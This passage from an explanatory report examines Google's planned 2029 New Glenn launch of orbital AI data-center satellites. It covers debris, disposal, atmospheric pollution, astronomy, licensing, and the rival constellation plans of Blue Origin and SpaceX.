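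Akhavan-Tafti also proposes onboard sensors to detect small, untracked debris so that the satellites can dodge it. That looks impractical, because a sensor that spotted a piece 100 km away would give 10 seconds' warning. In that time, a typical electric thruster would move a four-ton satellite about a millimeter. Shielding and spare parts are better protection against small debris.

Avoiding collisions also depends on working satellites and good tracking. *An Orbital House of Cards* introduces the CRASH Clock, which measures how soon to expect a collision if all satellites stopped maneuvering, for example because of a severe solar storm or a software failure. That time would be shorter within a tight cluster, because a satellite in a slightly wrong orbit can drift as far as its neighbor in about a day.

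*Coverage and Rate Analysis of Follower-Based LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) warns that collisions become hard to avoid when the orbits of two clusters intersect. This matters little for one research flight, but it could matter more if several companies build clusters in dawn-dusk orbits.

### How would Google dispose of them?

At 650 km, the thin air still slows satellites down. With average solar activity, the example satellite would fall in roughly five years if it tumbled with its panels extended. A compact satellite would take about 25 years, and a solid aluminum ball 10 cm wide nearly 50. Changes in solar activity could make these periods several times longer or shorter, because the upper atmosphere swells when the Sun is active.

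The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule in 2022 that satellites must leave orbit within five years of finishing their missions. A failed Google satellite might meet that limit through drag alone, but only just. A working one can lower itself, in one of two ways:

- An electric thruster can spiral down to about 350 km, where drag soon does the rest. This takes about 45 kg of propellant for a four-ton satellite, but nobody can choose where the satellite comes down.
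- A chemical engine can drop the satellite over an empty stretch of ocean in one short burn, which takes about 300 kg of propellant.

ESA reports that only 57% of satellites over 1,000 kg that have ended their missions since 2020 are on course to leave low Earth orbit within even 25 years. ESA's own projects must meet the five-year limit and keep the chance of hitting anything larger than 1 cm between the end of the mission and re-entry below one in 1,000. The collision limit doesn't apply to Google, but by the estimate above, the example satellite would exceed it in less than a week with its panels extended.

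Google must also keep old satellites from exploding. Accidental breakups have averaged about ten a year over the past two decades, and ESA finds that causes other than collisions, such as propulsion failures, are still the main source of debris. Operators can reduce the risk by emptying fuel tanks and disconnecting batteries.

New Glenn's second stage is the heaviest object the 2029 launch could leave in orbit, and it may weigh more than all the satellites together. After releasing the satellites, Blue Origin would need to fire the stage's engines again to bring it down safely.

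### What burns up, and what reaches the ground?

Most of a satellite melts or vaporizes on the way down, but titanium tanks, steel parts and some glass or ceramic optics can survive. US rules generally require that each satellite's falling pieces have less than a one in 10,000 chance of killing or injuring someone. At that limit, the combined risk would be one in 2,000 for five satellites and about one in 120 for 81. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered in 2025. ESA calls the danger to any individual extremely low, but expects total casualties to grow with the number of re-entries unless designs become safer.

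Satellites leave metal in the atmosphere when they burn up. In 2023, a team led by US government scientists reported finding aluminum and other spacecraft metals in about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. Aluminum oxide could speed up chemical reactions that destroy ozone.

A 2024 modeling study estimated that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of aluminum oxide when it burns up in the atmosphere. At that ratio, 20 tons of Google satellites would leave about 2.4 tons, compared with the study's estimate of 17 tons for all satellite re-entries in 2022. A cluster of 81 would leave nearly 40 tons each time Google replaced it. These figures are crude because an AI satellite contains a different mix of materials from the satellite in the study.

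The size of the effect on ozone is much less certain. The particles may take decades to sink from where satellites burn up to the ozone layer, and scientists have few direct measurements of how they form. In 2026, researchers in a private jet followed two re-entering satellites to study the pollution (Pultarova, *2 satellites just burned up in Earth's atmosphere*, 2026). Orbital data centers are already part of this debate (SatNews, *Orbital Data Center Constellations Face Scrutiny Over Atmospheric Re-entry Pollution*, 2026).

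Launches also pollute the atmosphere. New Glenn's first stage probably burns around 250 tons of methane, which produces about 700 tons of carbon dioxide. Supplying 500 kilowatts from the US grid for five years would produce about 8,000 tons, more than ten times as much. But this comparison leaves out manufacturing, leaked methane and soot. Soot in the stratosphere warms the climate hundreds of times as much per kilogram as soot near the ground, and there are few measurements of how much soot methane-fueled rockets emit there. Scientific American cites independent experts who warn that orbital data centers could have larger environmental and climate effects than those on the ground.

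### Would they interfere with astronomy?

Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit stay in sunlight while the ground below is in twilight. Astronomers look for asteroids close to the Sun during twilight. Pultarova (2026) reports in *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky* that astronomers fear a visible band of satellites across the sky.

Each satellite would look about one two-hundredth as wide as the Moon, so it would appear as a moving point, and a few of them would not form a band. The fear that data centers will block the view of stars and planets is about structures several kilometers wide. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* calculates that these would look almost as wide as the Moon.

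From the ground, Google's cluster would look about a third as wide as the Moon, with 81 moving points inside it. It could ruin any telescope image it crossed, but it would ruin fewer images than 81 satellites spread across the sky. Its brightness is hard to predict without a detailed design. An observer directly below would see the solar panels edge-on, which should make the cluster look dimmer.

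### Which licenses does the 2029 flight need?

Assuming Google operates the satellites from the United States, the main approvals are these:

- The FCC must license the satellites' radio links. It also reviews the operator's plans for avoiding debris and disposing of the satellites, and passes the frequency details to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use.
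- The Federal Aviation Administration must license the launch, which is Blue Origin's responsibility. It also reviews the payload.
- The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration must license any cameras that can take images of the Earth, if the satellites carry them.
- Other countries must approve any ground stations on their territory, as Norway would for one in Svalbard.

Laser links between satellites don't need an FCC radio license. An application for the radio links would normally state the satellites' number, orbit and disposal plan. Google has not announced most of these details.

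The number of satellites is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the FCC has licensed SpaceX to deploy a million for computing. Opponents are trying to overturn that decision because of collision and pollution risks (Pultarova, 2026, *Pollution and collision risks*). If they succeed, a later Google constellation could face stricter conditions, but a research flight with a few satellites probably would not.

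## Why is Google buying a launch from a company with its own plans for computing in orbit?

Google probably chose Blue Origin's New Glenn because few other rockets could carry several rack-size satellites at once, and because SpaceX, the obvious alternative, is an even closer competitor. Blue Origin has applied to put up to 51,600 data-center satellites in orbit but had launched none by July 2026. SpaceX has permission for a million and also owns xAI, an AI company that competes with Google. Satellite companies often buy launches from competitors, as Amazon did from SpaceX.

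### What Blue Origin plans to build

Blue Origin calls its orbital data center plan Project Sunrise. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), a notice dated 17 April, describes up to 51,600 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 km, with about 300 to 1,000 satellites in each orbital plane. The 650 km altitude in Google's 2025 paper falls within Project Sunrise's altitude range, so the two companies' satellites could end up orbiting near each other.

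The notice gives no size or power for the satellites. If they resembled the 100-kilowatt example from earlier sections and each rocket carried five, launching them all would take more than 10,000 New Glenn flights, or 28 years at one flight a day. The number of satellites is best read as the maximum Blue Origin wants its license to allow.

According to GeekWire, the satellites would send data mainly by laser and reach the ground through other networks, including Blue Origin's own TeraWave. Blue Origin announced TeraWave in January 2026 as a communication network of 5,408 satellites and planned to start deploying it in the fourth quarter of 2027. In low Earth orbit, 5,280 satellites would offer each customer up to 144 gigabits per second by radio. The other 128 would fly higher and offer up to 6 terabits per second by laser. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Blue Origin was still seeking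 FCC clearance for TeraWave.

TeraWave's intended customers include data centers. A network like this could also relay data for Google's satellites, which could otherwise reach any one ground station for only minutes at a time. Neither company appears to have announced such an arrangement.

The FCC had not approved Blue Origin's Project Sunrise by 25 November 2026. That day it approved SpaceX's application, the only one for an orbital data center constellation to succeed so far, as Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Blue Origin has asked the FCC to waive several rules, including one that calls for a processing round, in which competitors can apply for the same frequencies at the same time. Another would require half the satellites to be in orbit within six years. The FCC gave SpaceX 12 years to do this, so it may well be flexible with Blue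 Origin too.

Several organizations have objected:

- NASA raised concerns about the safety of its astronauts and science missions, though it said it had filed similar comments on other large constellations (Forrester, 2026, *NASA objects to Blue Origin’s 51,600 satellites*).
- The American Astronomical Society (2026) asked the FCC to deny the application. That is unlikely to work, because the FCC ruled in SpaceX's case that effects on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction.
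- SpaceX sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's petition against SpaceX's own constellation and asked it to apply the same reasoning to Blue Origin.

In October 2026, Blue Origin also committed $550 million to a satellite complex in Texas, and Bezos confirmed a $10 billion sale of shares, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Commits $550M to Texas Satellite Complex* (2026). This spending isn't strong evidence for Project Sunrise, since TeraWave alone could keep a factory busy for years. As of May 2026, Blue Origin had never operated its own satellites, according to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026), an analysis for the Secure World Foundation, which works on space safety.

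In October 2025 Bezos predicted gigawatt data centers in space but said the shift from the ground would take more than 10 years (Cosmic Log's *Jeff Bezos sees orbital data centers as ‘next step’ in space*, 2025). In May 2026 he called forecasts of two to three years "a little ambitious" and said AI chips and launches had to become cheaper first. He also said companies would need all the capacity they could get on the ground in the near term.

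That puts Bezos's estimate close to that of Google's researchers, who think launch could become cheap enough by the mid-2030s. Bezos doesn't expect the business to be large by 2029, so Blue Origin has little reason to see a few Google satellites that year as a threat.

### How close are Google and SpaceX?

Google and SpaceX are business partners as well as competitors. Google first invested in SpaceX in 2015, and SpaceX launched Google's prototype in October 2026. In May 2026, Google held about 6.1% of the company, according to cislunarspace.cn's *Google in Talks with SpaceX Over Orbital Data Center Launch Deal* (2026). The stake could be lower now, because SpaceX was then preparing to sell shares to the public, new shares would dilute Google's holding, and Google may have sold some of its own.

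Even so, the stake is worth far more than any launch contract. SpaceX and xAI were together valued at $1.25 trillion when they merged in February 2026, according to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026). At that valuation, a 6.1% stake would be worth about $76 billion. But owning part of SpaceX gives Google almost no discount on a launch. If Google paid SpaceX $100 million and three-quarters of that were profit, Google's share would be less than $5 million.

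On 12 May 2026, Google confirmed talks with "SpaceX and others" about future Suncatcher flights (McLaughlin, 2026, *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher*). To Vima's *SpaceX and Google Are in Talks to Launch Data Centers in Orbit* cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Google was also talking to other rocket companies. Google does not appear to have said how the SpaceX talks ended. It could still book SpaceX for other flights, since nothing public suggests that the Blue Origin agreement is exclusive.

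SpaceX's constellation, Starmind, would be much larger than Blue Origin's. The FCC approved up to a million satellites six days after Google announced the New Glenn booking. Each would be 70 to 75 meters long and orbit at an altitude between 500 and 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). SpaceX has to launch one by November 2033, a tenth of them by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040. If it only just met the 2035 deadline, it would then have to launch 180,000 a year, more than 50 times the number of Starlink satellites it launched in 2025.

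SpaceX described the project more cautiously to investors. Christensen and Shi point out that the company's stock-market filing lists unproven technology, doubts about commercial viability and possible Starship delays among the risks.

### Which other rockets could carry the satellites in 2029?

The table compares the main candidates, using approximate figures from their makers. It omits Chinese rockets because US export rules effectively bar American companies from using them.

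| Rocket | Payload to low Earth orbit | Fairing width | Connection to Google's competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Glenn 7x2 | 45 tons | 7 meters | Blue Origin plans Project Sunrise |
| Falcon Heavy | Up to 64 tons, if SpaceX recovers no boosters | 5.2 meters | SpaceX plans Starmind |
| Starship | 100 tons or more (planned) | 9 meters | SpaceX plans Starmind |
| Vulcan | 27 tons | 5.4 meters | Uses Blue Origin's engines |
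| Ariane 6 | 22 tons | 5.4 meters | Independent of both companies |

New Glenn's main advantage is its wide fairing, which could hold five of the 100-kilowatt example satellites by the volume estimate in the New Glenn section. A standard five-meter fairing has half the volume and would hold only two, so launching five would take three flights. Longer fairings would help somewhat. If Google's satellites turn out much smaller, this advantage mostly disappears.

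Starship has even more room, but it was still in development in 2026, so booking it then was risky. New Glenn is also risky, though it has already put customers' payloads into orbit.

Vulcan, United Launch Alliance's rocket, wouldn't fully protect Google from Blue Origin's problems, because it uses the same BE-4 engines as New Glenn. Ariane 6 is the most independent choice. It launches from French Guiana, where rockets can fly north over open ocean toward the pole, so it would avoid the detour New Glenn needs from Florida. But it has the smallest payload in the table and is not reusable.

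Google therefore had no easy way to avoid competitors. Both American companies with large reusable rockets want to build orbital data centers themselves.

### What would Blue Origin learn about Google's satellites?

Preparations for a commercial launch usually go like this:

1. The customer tells the launch company each satellite's mass, folded size and target orbit, and how it attaches to the rocket.
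2. The customer supplies a computer model of the satellite's stiffness and weight distribution. The launch company combines it with a model of the rocket to predict how hard the satellite will shake.
3. The customer describes anything dangerous on board, such as batteries, propellant and pressurized tanks.
4. In the last weeks, engineers from both companies attach the satellites to the rocket and close the fairing around them.

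Blue Origin doesn't need to know how the chips work, what software they run or what the satellites cost. It also wouldn't normally see the results that matter most after launch, such as temperatures, computing errors and how many chips fail.

The mass could still be useful to a competitor. Suppose five satellites weigh 20 tons and Blue Origin's engineers guess from the folded solar panels that each produces 100 kilowatts. They could then estimate that Google needs about 40 kg per kilowatt, one of the biggest factors in the cost of computing in orbit.

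Launch contracts normally limit who can see such information and forbid using it for anything but the launch. These limits are harder to enforce when the launch company also designs similar satellites. But some of the information will become public anyway. Google's application for radio frequencies would normally describe the satellites, and other companies' satellites can photograph them in orbit. Blue Origin would also learn most of it only a year or two before launch, when its own first design may be well advanced.

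### Who decides when the satellites fly?

A delay is probably a bigger risk to Google than the loss of secrets. Blue Origin controls the rockets, the pad and the order of launches, and it will also need rockets for its own satellites. If launches of its TeraWave satellites start on time in late 2027, they will add to the existing queue of customers throughout the year before Google's flight.

A contract can limit this risk by requiring Blue Origin to pay for long delays, letting Google cancel and recover its money after a certain date, or setting rules for which customer flies first. The public doesn't know which of these terms Google obtained. None of them would make up for a year lost to delays, and a refund is little help if every other suitable rocket is booked.

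Blue Origin has good reasons to treat Google fairly. Reuters describes the booking as a major future mission for a company that wants to expand its launch business after delays and the explosion. If Blue Origin put its own satellites ahead of Google's, Amazon and other customers would notice. It is more likely that New Glenn will fly less often than planned and an urgent NASA or military mission will go first.

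Google's best protection is to design satellites that also fit another rocket. That may mean folding them more tightly or making them strong enough for a rougher launch, and Google would have to repeat some of the engineering analysis. Designing for two rockets adds mass and expense, but it makes Google's threat to switch rockets believable.

### How Amazon bought launches from its competitor

Amazon faced a similar choice with its internet satellites, which compete with SpaceX's Starlink. In April 2022 it booked up to 83 launches with Blue Origin, United Launch Alliance and Arianespace, but none with SpaceX, then the world's busiest launch company. A pension fund that owned Amazon shares sued in 2023, alleging that the board had failed to consider SpaceX properly and had favored Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin.

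The FCC required Amazon to have half of its 3,236 satellites in orbit by July 2026, but all three new rockets were late, and none had flown by December 2023. That month, Amazon bought three launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9. SpaceX flew them between July and October 2025 with 24 satellites each. Blue Origin has not yet launched any of Amazon's satellites.

So SpaceX, a competitor, launched Amazon's satellites before Blue Origin, which Amazon's founder owns. SpaceX could have refused or delayed the launches to protect Starlink, but it didn't. OneWeb, another Starlink competitor, lost its Russian rockets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, turned to SpaceX within weeks and launched with it that December.

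Amazon's case also shows that a second supplier helps most when its rocket is already flying. Having three suppliers from the start didn't protect Amazon from delay, because all three were waiting for new rockets. Falcon Heavy or Ariane 6 would protect Google better than another rocket still in development.

The comparison with Amazon is imperfect because Amazon has thousands of nearly identical satellites and can split them among rockets as it likes, while Google has a single flight of a few large ones. Those may be hard to move to another rocket if they need New Glenn's fairing. But Google doesn't appear to have a license deadline for the 2029 flight, so it can wait longer than Amazon could.

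### Who has flown what?

Google has flown more AI hardware than either of the companies with bigger plans. The table's launch counts for Google's competitors come from newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026). They cover launches up to 31 July 2026 and exclude satellites built mainly for communication.

| Company | Computing satellites flown | Next dated step | Stated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
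| Google | 1, with four TPUs | Two more prototypes in 2027, then New Glenn in early 2029 | No constellation announced; 81 satellites in a research example |
| Blue Origin | None | Start of the TeraWave communication network in late 2027 | 51,600, awaiting FCC approval |
| SpaceX | None | One satellite by November 2033, the FCC's deadline | 1 million, approved by the FCC |
| Starcloud | 1, with an Nvidia H100 | Starcloud-2, planned for October 2026 | 88,000, in an FCC application |
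| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (China) | 12 | Expansion to 192 satellites, with no date given | 2,800 |

The date for Starcloud-2 comes from EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing* (2026), which described plans as of March. Starcloud's first satellite weighs only 60 kg.

The Chinese program, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has launched the most satellites of the five. Satellite count is a poor measure of computing power, though, and a 2029 Google satellite with a full rack could well outperform many small ones. A newer Chinese company, Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology, plans just 16 satellites in dawn-dusk orbits but reportedly has access to $8.4 billion in credit, according to Christensen and Shi. That suggests it will build much larger satellites or expand later.

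SpaceX, Starcloud, Blue Origin and a fourth American company, Cowboy Space, have applied for a total of about 1.16 million satellites, but by the end of July they had launched one. An application costs little compared with a satellite, and it secures a place in the regulatory process, so even a company that expects to wait ten years has reason to file now. Li and colleagues call such plans visions and "not proof" that very large data centers in orbit are practical.

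Launch counts also don't measure experience running satellites and computers in orbit. SpaceX has built and operated thousands of Starlink satellites with laser links, experience that Google and Blue Origin lack. Kepler Communications, a much smaller company, already runs an orbital data center with 44 graphics processors, according to S&P Global.

### An ordinary purchase or a hedge against SpaceX?

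Google does not appear to have explained publicly why it chose Blue Origin over SpaceX, so both readings are inference.

The deal makes sense as an ordinary purchase. Google talked to several launch companies and picked one with a large fairing and a rocket that has reached orbit. Blue Origin may also have offered a good price or generous terms after a failed mission and an explosion. Google needed only one flight, and a research project can tolerate a late launch better than a commercial service can.

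Google may want a hedge against relying on SpaceX, which launches the most satellites and, since its merger with xAI, also owns one of Google's competitors in AI. If orbital data centers become important and only SpaceX can launch them cheaply, SpaceX could charge as much as Google was willing to pay, or save its best launch slots for Starmind.

A second launch supplier could save Google far more than the 2029 flight is likely to cost. At 40 kg per kilowatt, one gigawatt of computing satellites would weigh 40,000 tons. If competition between launch companies lowered the price by $100 per kilogram, Google would save $4 billion on launching them.

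But one flight does little to create that competition. New Glenn already has Amazon, NASA and the US military as customers, and it would almost certainly survive without Google. If Google were seriously worried about depending on SpaceX, it would probably have reserved several launches or taken options on more. Its stake in SpaceX also protects it somewhat, since Google would gain if SpaceX came to dominate the business.

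The ordinary explanation is therefore enough to account for this booking. The hedge is a plausible extra benefit, mainly because Google's engineers will learn to work with a second heavy-lift company before they need one. That experience would help Google bargain with SpaceX in the 2030s if New Glenn is flying often by then.
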